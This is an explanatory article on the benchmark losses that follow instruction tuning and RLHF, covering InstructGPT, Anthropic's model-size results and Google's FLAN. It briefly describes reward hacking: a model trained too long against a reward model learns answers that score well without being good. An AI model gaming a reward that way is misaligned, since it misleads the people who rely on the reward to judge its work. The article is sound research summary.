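# Benchmark losses after instruction tuning and RLHF: what has been measured

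## How a chat model is made and how a loss is measured

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model that can only continue text. Its developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its answers, until it responds to requests the way users want. This further training can lower the model's scores on some benchmarks, the standard tests of question answering, reading comprehension, translation and exam knowledge. OpenAI reported such drops in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and other researchers have since looked for them in many other models.

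A base model has been trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model that its developers have turned into an assistant, whether they call the result "instruct", "aligned" or "chat". Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. A regression occurs when a chat model scores lower than its own base model on the same benchmark.

An alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. Benchmark studies use the term narrowly, counting only losses that show up as lower scores and leaving out resources such as money or computing time.

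### From base model to chat model

Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. A program cuts a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The largest model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. This objective doesn't specifically reward answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the web contains many lists of quiz questions.

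Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions followed by good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the kind of answers it wanted, and the resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. This is far less text than the pretraining collection, but it is enough to teach the model that an answer should follow a question.

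People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to rate answers in their place. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (nine answers make 36 pairs), and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher reward, r. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. If two rewards differ by 2, the predicted chance that a contractor would choose the higher-scoring answer is 88%. The reward model learns the raters' preferences in style as well as their judgments of correctness. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, for instance, that their models hedge on simple questions partly because the contractors had instructions to reward epistemic humility.

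Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these rewards to change the chat model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If training goes on too long, the model learns to give answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the instruction-tuned model. To repair regressions, OpenAI also tried a variant, PPO-ptx, that mixes ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

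Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University proposed in 2023, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For each answer, let g be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss on a pair is −log σ(β(g(preferred) − g(rejected))). Training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The constant β serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

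### The benchmarks that recur

SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension by having the model answer questions from a passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD v2, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the earlier Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales but doesn't name it, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" Abstaining on such a question earns 1, and any other response earns 0. About half the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100, and a model that never abstains loses those points. Specialized systems passed the human score on SQuAD v2 in March 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), so the benchmark is now useful mainly for before-and-after comparisons.

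The questions in *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) require counting, sorting or arithmetic. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many dollars above that estimate it sold for, and the reference answer is 4300000. An answer with the wrong number scores 0, even if all its other words match.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions come with supporting documents, but people testing language models usually leave these out, so both become tests of remembered facts. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took questions such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice) from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) used real Google searches, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" (jet-black).

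*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) asks a model to choose the right continuation of a passage from four endings. In a sample item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet before it runs away again. The other three endings are machine-written. Random guessing scores 25%, and people score over 95%. The task is close to what pretraining teaches, since the right ending is the text that actually came next.

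MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered 14,079 test questions, at least 100 per subject, for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). One short question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76.

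WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, supplies test sentences with human translations. An item might pair "The shop opens on Monday" with "Le magasin ouvre lundi". The usual score, BLEU, rises with the number of words and short word sequences that the output shares with the human translation. A good translation loses points if it uses different words or begins with "Here is the translation".

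### Prompts and marking

In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains an instruction or a question but no solved examples. In few-shot testing, the prompt starts with solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments and five in those on MMLU. These examples don't change the model's parameters, but they show what kind of answer the tester wants and in what format. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes zero-shot tests as "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not be able to guess the format.

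GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several (few-shot). On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot for the same model. Changing the prompt can therefore move a score by six or seven points without any further training. Zero-shot testing tends to favour the chat model, which has learned to treat a question on its own as a request for an answer. Few-shot examples give the base model much of the same guidance, so they may reveal a regression that zero-shot testing hides. Comparing a few-shot base model with a zero-shot chat model mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

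There are also two ways to mark an answer. In probability scoring, the tester gives the model the question and reads off the probability it assigns to each option, without having it write anything. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:" and took the most probable as the model's answer. Where the options are whole sentences, as in HellaSwag, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) points out that this sum favours short options, because each extra token adds a number no greater than 0. Testers commonly correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens.

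In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and a program or a person marks it. This is closer to how people use a chat model, but it puts base models at a disadvantage because they may produce text that nobody can read as a choice from A to D. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that probability scoring is more common for models in pretraining, while matching written answers is standard after post-training. Base and chat scores from different sources may therefore differ in method as well as in model. Testers sometimes have to use written answers because they can't get a model's probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) did so for closed models and used probabilities for models with public parameters.

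The scoring method can change a chat model's result by about 20 points. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on zero-shot MMLU, using only chat models. Gemma-7b-Inst, a small Google model, scored 30.2% by the probability of its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. Meta's Llama2-7b-Chat scored 34.9% and 43.1%. A chat model may open with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", which makes the letter probabilities at the first position a poor guide to its eventual choice, so first-token scoring can understate its ability. A similar pattern appeared outside exam questions in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024), where scoring the option labels worked best for every model except the instruction-tuned GPT, which did slightly better when it wrote freely.

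Scoring generated answers can also put the chat model at a disadvantage when the marking is mechanical. *SQuAD* (2016) set out two measures that later benchmarks adopted. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

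Hugging Face's copy of the dataset includes the question "Which NFL team won Super Bowl 50?", with the reference answer "Denver Broncos". A base model that has seen a few examples writes "Denver Broncos" and gets full marks. The chat model writes "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50.", which is six words long once the article and full stop are removed. Exact match is 0. Two of the six words are in the reference, so precision is 2/6, and both reference words appear, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (4/3) = 0.5. The chat model's answer is correct, but it gets half credit under F1 and none under exact match.

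People also lose points this way. They scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the original SQuAD, and most mismatches came from including or leaving out phrases that didn't change the meaning. Scoring can be harsher on SQuAD v2. A chat model that replies "The passage does not name the treaty" has in substance abstained, but a scoring program that requires an empty answer will give the reply 0 unless the tester has set it up to recognize such sentences.

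### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the range of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the usual 95% confidence interval. For a model at 70% on all 14,079 MMLU questions the standard error is 0.4 points. On a single MMLU subject with 100 questions it is 4.6 points, and the interval runs from 61% to 79%. Falls of a few points in single subjects mean very little on their own.

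The formula is for questions marked right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that for fractional scores such as F1 it tends to give intervals that are too wide. A worse problem is that it can give intervals that are too narrow when questions are related. DROP has 9,622 test questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this with Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

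When two models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. As an invented example, suppose a base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and its chat version gets 670. If the two scores are treated as independent, each has a standard error of about 1.5 points and their difference has one of √(1.45² + 1.49²) ≈ 2.1 points, so a 3-point fall is within the range of chance. But suppose the question-by-question record shows that the chat model lost 60 questions the base model had right, gained 30 it had wrong, and scored the same on the other 910. Only the 90 changed questions affect the difference, and its standard error is now √((0.09 − 0.03²)/1,000), or about 0.9 points. The same 3-point fall is then more than three standard errors from zero.

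Paired comparison is more precise because the two models' results are correlated. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. Miller expects some correlation even between unrelated models; a chat model and the base model it was trained from should show more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, since it adds statistical power without requiring more data, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to the common case of one base model and several fine-tuned versions. Published tables seldom allow paired comparison, because they give averages without results for individual questions. Readers who have only the averages must use the wider, unpaired error.

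A reported regression may therefore be a lost skill, a changed answering habit or noise. A paired interval that excludes zero is good evidence against noise from the choice of questions. It does not account for variation between training runs, since the same recipe with a different random start produces a slightly different model. A changed habit is the better explanation if the gap shrinks under another prompt or scoring method, or if correct answers such as "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50" were marked wrong. If the gap remains after these checks, a lost skill is the most likely explanation, though an untried prompt might still bring the skill back.

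## OpenAI's before-and-after tests of InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API, replacing GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the change, said that training only on API customers' tasks could make the models worse at some academic tasks. It listed this drawback as an "alignment tax". OpenAI worried that developers would not adopt alignment methods that made their models worse at other tasks.

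Ouyang and colleagues published the scores in March 2022. They tested GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models on the same benchmarks with the same prompts and scoring, so the comparison avoids the differences in method that distort many later ones.

### The training data and the models

OpenAI trained chat versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each stage of training had its own prompts. For instruction tuning, contractors wrote example answers to 12,725 prompts, most of which they had also written. For the reward model, they ranked answers to 33,207 prompts, about four fifths of them from customers. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers.

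Over 96% of the training data is in English. Customers had typed the prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and most wanted something open-ended. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Only 2.6% were questions about a text supplied in the prompt, which is what SQuAD v2 and DROP test. Translation had no category of its own. The training data therefore included few examples of the skills where losses later appeared.

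The published scores cover GPT-3 and three chat versions: SFT (after instruction tuning), PPO (after reinforcement learning without pretraining text) and PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI calls InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the scored SFT models on 16 passes through the contractors' answers, but it started reinforcement learning from different SFT models, trained on only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The difference between the PPO and SFT scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

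### The losses at 175 billion parameters

For SQuAD v2, DROP and French-to-English translation, the models wrote their answers, always choosing the most probable next token. The scoring program kept only the text before the first line break. The SQuAD v2 prompt included an instruction to write "Not in background." when the passage did not contain the answer, so a model that followed it got credit for abstaining. HellaSwag used probability scoring, averaged per token. Few-shot prompts contained four extra passages with questions for SQuAD v2 and DROP, and 15 solved examples for HellaSwag and translation.

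These scores are for the 175B models. HellaSwag is scored in percent, SQuAD v2 and DROP by F1, and translation by BLEU on sentences from WMT 2015.

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuAD v2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
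| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

PPO without pretraining text scored below GPT-3 in all eight rows. With examples in the prompt, it scored 17.8 points lower on SQuAD v2, 13.4 on translation, 7.5 on DROP and 3.2 on HellaSwag. Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain these gaps. Even the smallest, on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, is more than five standard errors from zero when the two scores are treated as independent. The zero-shot SQuAD v2 score of 43.7 is lower than a program would get by always abstaining, which would answer about half the questions correctly.

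The SFT model's score on DROP depended heavily on the prompt. Instruction tuning lowered its score by almost 12 points when the prompt had no examples, but with four example passages it did slightly better than GPT-3. It evidently could still count and subtract, and tuning had changed how it responded to a question without examples. The PPO model's few-shot score, however, stayed well below GPT-3's.

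OpenAI singled out these four benchmarks because of their losses, and other results were mixed. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the few-shot F1 of the PPO model was 36.0 against GPT-3's 45.4. On RTE, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy went up from 61.4% to 71.1%. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative stayed at 94.4%. Summaries of news articles overlapped more with the reference summaries than GPT-3's did. (The paper prints identical scores for news articles and Reddit posts, so one of those two rows is probably a copying error.)

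### Mixing pretraining text back in

PPO-ptx was OpenAI's remedy. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

Here E is an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. π_RL is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and π_SFT is the probability assigned by the instruction-tuned model it started from.

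The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the answer. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

The second term is the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. If training has made an answer 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14. On the reward model's scale, a contractor would prefer an answer with a 0.14 advantage about 53% of the time, so a barely noticeable improvement is enough to offset the penalty for a very large change in probability.

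The last term is the next-token training on pretraining text, weighted by γ = 27.8. For the plain PPO models, γ is 0. The two weights multiply different kinds of quantity, so their sizes are not comparable.

OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, about two million in all. This doubled the training time. Even so, training the 175B PPO-ptx model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second).

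The next table gives the change from the GPT-3 model of the same size, in points. Negative numbers are regressions.

| Benchmark | Prompt | PPO 1.3B | PPO 6B | PPO 175B | PPO-ptx 1.3B | PPO-ptx 6B | PPO-ptx 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | zero-shot | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| SQuAD v2 | few-shot | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | zero-shot | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
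| DROP | few-shot | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| French to English | zero-shot | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| French to English | few-shot | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

PPO-ptx more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag, beating GPT-3 at every size. In translation, it recovered more than half of the loss in every case but left a gap of two to five BLEU points. With few-shot prompts, the SQuAD v2 loss nearly disappeared and the DROP gap shrank to under two points. The remaining DROP gap may be due to chance. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points for the 175B difference, but Miller's correction for questions that share a passage would roughly triple it, to about 2.

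The remedy, PPO-ptx, did not fully reverse the losses in zero-shot reading comprehension. At 1.3B and 6B, it did no better than plain PPO on SQuAD v2. At 175B, it recovered most of the SQuAD v2 loss but hardly any of the loss on DROP, where it scored 15.2 against GPT-3's 27.5. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD v2 and translation. OpenAI was less careful in its announcement, where it claimed that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities as measured by academic tests, a claim that the DROP score alone contradicts.

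The repaired scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP are partly a product of how OpenAI chose γ. It tried a range of values on the 1.3B model and checked them against those two benchmarks. Values of 20 or more removed the regressions there but lowered reward somewhat, and 27.8 seemed to work at all three sizes. HellaSwag and translation are therefore fairer tests. The HellaSwag gain may still have little to do with the chat training, because PPO-ptx also received extra next-token training, which is close to what HellaSwag measures, and OpenAI did not report a GPT-3 model with the same extra training and no RLHF.

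A chat model's benchmark scores also depend on when the developer stops reinforcement learning. When OpenAI trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, in three runs with different random seeds, its scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In seven of the eight rows, plain PPO lowered the 175B model's score more than either smaller model's, but Anthropic, testing its own models the same year, found that the larger ones lost little or nothing. The 175B model started with higher scores, so it had more room to fall. It was also trained with the same 6B reward model as the smaller ones, and OpenAI did not test whether a larger reward model would have reduced the losses.

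### What the contractors preferred

The contractors rated PPO-ptx about as highly as plain PPO, so the fix barely reduced the quality that OpenAI was training for. Ratings dropped slightly for the larger models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. In direct comparisons, the contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to put it into an instruction-following mode. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

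OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the academic datasets' focus on classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of customers' use, by the contractors' count. The losses on SQuAD v2 and DROP are real, but they concern a small part of what these customers did with the models.

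### Why a larger KL penalty did worse

OpenAI tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, could replace the pretraining text. In this test on the 1.3B model, OpenAI set γ to 0, used GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the usual value. The scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Measuring the penalty from the instruction-tuned model gave similar results.

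Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical, and the formula suggests a reason. The penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, and few customers sent a French sentence to translate or a Wikipedia passage with questions. Because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers, a change that improves its short stories can also alter its translations without affecting the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Some of the loss may also have come from the earlier instruction tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

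A large β also blocks the learning that OpenAI wanted. At β = 2.0, making an answer 1,000 times as probable lowers the reward by 13.8 points, and answers rarely differ in reward by that much. In a separate test, with the pretraining text included in training, contractors gave the best ratings to models with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings to those with β at 0 or 2.

### Truthfulness and invented facts

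Some scores improved, including those on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" A base model may repeat the misconception because it is common in the pretraining text. Human raters found that the PPO models gave true and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did, by a small but statistically significant margin. The exception was the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of its size.

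The size of the improvement on TruthfulQA depends heavily on whether people or language models judge the answers. OpenAI also used specially trained language models as judges, and they rated 25.1% of the 175B GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 75.2% for PPO and 68.9% for PPO-ptx. They also scored the 1.3B PPO-ptx model above GPT-3, while human raters had scored it below. The first version of the paper described InstructGPT as truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to just "more often" in the later conference version, and thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

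Mixing in pretraining text seems to have undone part of the improvement, at least by the automatic scores. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 58.8% of the 175B PPO model's answers were both true and informative, against 31.5% for PPO-ptx and 24.2% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can restore old faults along with old skills if the data contains those faults, and they suggest filtering toxic material out of the mixture.

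InstructGPT also improved on tasks in which the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization. Contractors found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's, averaged over the model sizes. The prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Even so, the result is surprising given InstructGPT's lower zero-shot score on SQuAD v2, a benchmark on which models also score better by sticking to the passage. If InstructGPT keeps closer to its source in customers' tasks, the lower score may have a cause other than poorer reading.

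### Answer style and lost skill

Another possible cause of the losses is answer format. A correct answer written as a full sentence earns only partial F1 credit, as in the Super Bowl example. A model that put an introductory line before its answer would score even lower, because OpenAI's scoring program discarded everything after the first line break.

Several of the results fit this explanation. Plain PPO lost far more on SQuAD v2 and translation, where the models wrote their answers, than on HellaSwag, where the testers used the models' probabilities. Example answers in the prompt, which show the model how short an answer should be, removed most of PPO-ptx's remaining loss on DROP. Reinforcement learning can also make answers longer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave consistently longer responses when PPO had pushed it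 too far towards high rewards.

Style is unlikely to explain all of the losses. HellaSwag involves no written answers, yet plain PPO still lost three to four points on it at 175B. Plain PPO also had large few-shot losses on SQuAD v2 and DROP, even though the examples showed the right format. WSC, a smaller benchmark, tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, as in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry." Few-shot accuracy on WSC fell from 79.8% to 65.4% under plain PPO, even though the scoring program looked only for a match between the noun and the model's text, a rule that mostly tolerates extra words. With 104 questions, that is a difference of 15 answers, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

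The published scores alone can't separate the loss due to style from the loss due to skill. OpenAI could have settled much of this by having people mark the written answers for correctness, as it did for TruthfulQA. It released the models' answers on these benchmarks, so others can re-mark them.

### One laboratory and one model family

All of these results come from one company's contractors, customers and base models. The benchmark table gives a single score for each model, without a range across repeated training runs. OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that the models in its API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, so the scores are not for the exact models customers were using.

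Later papers report similar losses in models other than GPT-3. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, fell after PPO and that PPO-ptx reduced the drop. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studied the same kind of forgetting under three training methods, including PPO and DPO. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) still measured severe losses from ordinary instruction tuning.

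## Tests across model sizes

At OpenAI, the largest model usually lost the most from RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found the reverse later in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models and raised those of large ones. Google had seen a similar split a year earlier with instruction tuning alone. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and later experiments suggest that training data can matter as much as size.

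### Anthropic's seven models

Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. At each size, Bai and colleagues compared the average scores of the chat model and its base model on seven benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, LAMBADA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage of fiction. The two ARC tests and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science tests, with questions such as why photosynthesis is the foundation of most food webs.

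The scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters fell on a wide variety of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues call severe. The 13B and 52B chat models scored about the same as their base models few-shot and higher zero-shot, though Bai and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They published these results as graphs, without a table of scores.

Since the large base models did as well as the chat models once their prompts contained solved examples, RLHF probably had much the same effect as the examples and added little knowledge or skill. Anthropic's programming results also suggest this. In HumanEval, a model is given the opening line and description of a Python function and writes the rest. Among models that Anthropic had already trained on code, RLHF lowered the scores of small ones and raised those of large ones. But the 52B code model without RLHF scored slightly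 higher than the RLHF version when its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful assistant, including a couple of coding examples.

### The exception: TriviaQA

TriviaQA was the one benchmark on which even the 13B and 52B chat models did not beat their base models. It is also the only one of the seven that requires models to recall a fact, such as which musical featured the song "The Street Where You Live", without answer options to choose from.

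The chat models may have lost some of their knowledge. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose helpful and honest answers but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken links. Training with a reward model fitted to such choices does little to preserve rarely used facts.

A change in answer style could also cause the losses. RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of wordings. Bai and colleagues warn that on a rigidly formatted test, the chat model may be unlikely to write any of the valid answers. This matters less in a multiple-choice test, where the tester only compares the listed options with one another. The published graphs don't show how much of the loss comes from lost knowledge and how much from changed style.

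The average doesn't show that TriviaQA is an exception. TriviaQA counts for one seventh of the average, so a one-point gain on each of the other six benchmarks would cancel a six-point loss on it.

### Two recipes and two sets of benchmarks

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measured different skills, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Five of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple-choice. OpenAI found its main losses on four benchmarks, three of which (SQuAD v2, DROP and translation) require written answers, and Anthropic tested none of those three. Anthropic's large models did not improve on TriviaQA, which also requires written answers, and that fits OpenAI's pattern. The clearest disagreement is on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's plain PPO models lost points at all three sizes, while Anthropic's two largest models gained, at least zero-shot.

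Anthropic's training also differed from OpenAI's. Its preparatory stage was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. It did not use OpenAI's instruction tuning, or add pretraining text during reinforcement learning as PPO-ptx does. For the distillation, Anthropic placed sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of other texts and recorded the probabilities that its 52B base model gave to the tokens that followed. Half of these texts came from the pretraining data and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Models of every size then learned to reproduce those probabilities without the sample conversations, over 350 million tokens. Bai and colleagues liken this to simple prompting. It probably changes a model less than training on contractors' answers does, and the pretraining text may have helped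 preserve existing skills.

A stronger KL penalty can't explain why Anthropic's large models kept their scores. Anthropic's coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. The KL divergence it multiplies was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, which is tiny on the reward model's scale. Bai and colleagues suspect the penalty was unnecessary.

Anthropic also trained reward models with up to 52B parameters, while OpenAI's had 6B, and Anthropic's raters judged their own live conversations with the models. Because the two papers' methods differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference preserved the scores.

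### What else changed with size

Anthropic's small models had several disadvantages besides their size. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models were trained on few answers like those that small models produce. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the benchmark results. Reinforcement learning was also less stable for small models, and Anthropic stopped some unstable runs early. In context distillation, the 52B model learned to imitate itself, while every other model learned to imitate a larger one. Training length does not explain the small models' losses, because Anthropic trained its larger models for longer.

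The test format also affected the trend. Anthropic's prompts for MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA list the options before asking for the answer, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. A model that only guesses will show no loss on a four-option test, since it scores about 25% before and after training. The small models' losses therefore probably came mainly from tests on which their base models beat chance, such as LAMBADA.

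### Google's instruction-tuning experiment

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN, a 137B Google model tuned on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. To study the effect of size, they tuned models with 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters on about 40 tasks. They held out three types of task for testing: factual questions without a source text, commonsense reasoning, and natural language inference, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Tuning substantially improved the 68B and 137B models on these held-out types but made the 8B and smaller models worse.

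Leaving whole task types out of training makes this a strict test of whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general. But the size experiment used only one split of the task types into training and test sets, and Wei and colleagues say they would ideally have averaged over several.

Zero-shot testing also exaggerated the large models' gains. Given "The dog runs." and an instruction to translate it into French, the untuned 137B model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with the GPT-3 paper's prompts, which they did not adapt to their model. Solved examples in the prompt make the comparison fairer, as these scores for the 137B model show. TriviaQA scores are exact-match percentages, SQuAD v2 scores are F1 and translation scores are BLEU.

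| Benchmark | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| SQuAD v2 | 11.1 | 40.9 | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |

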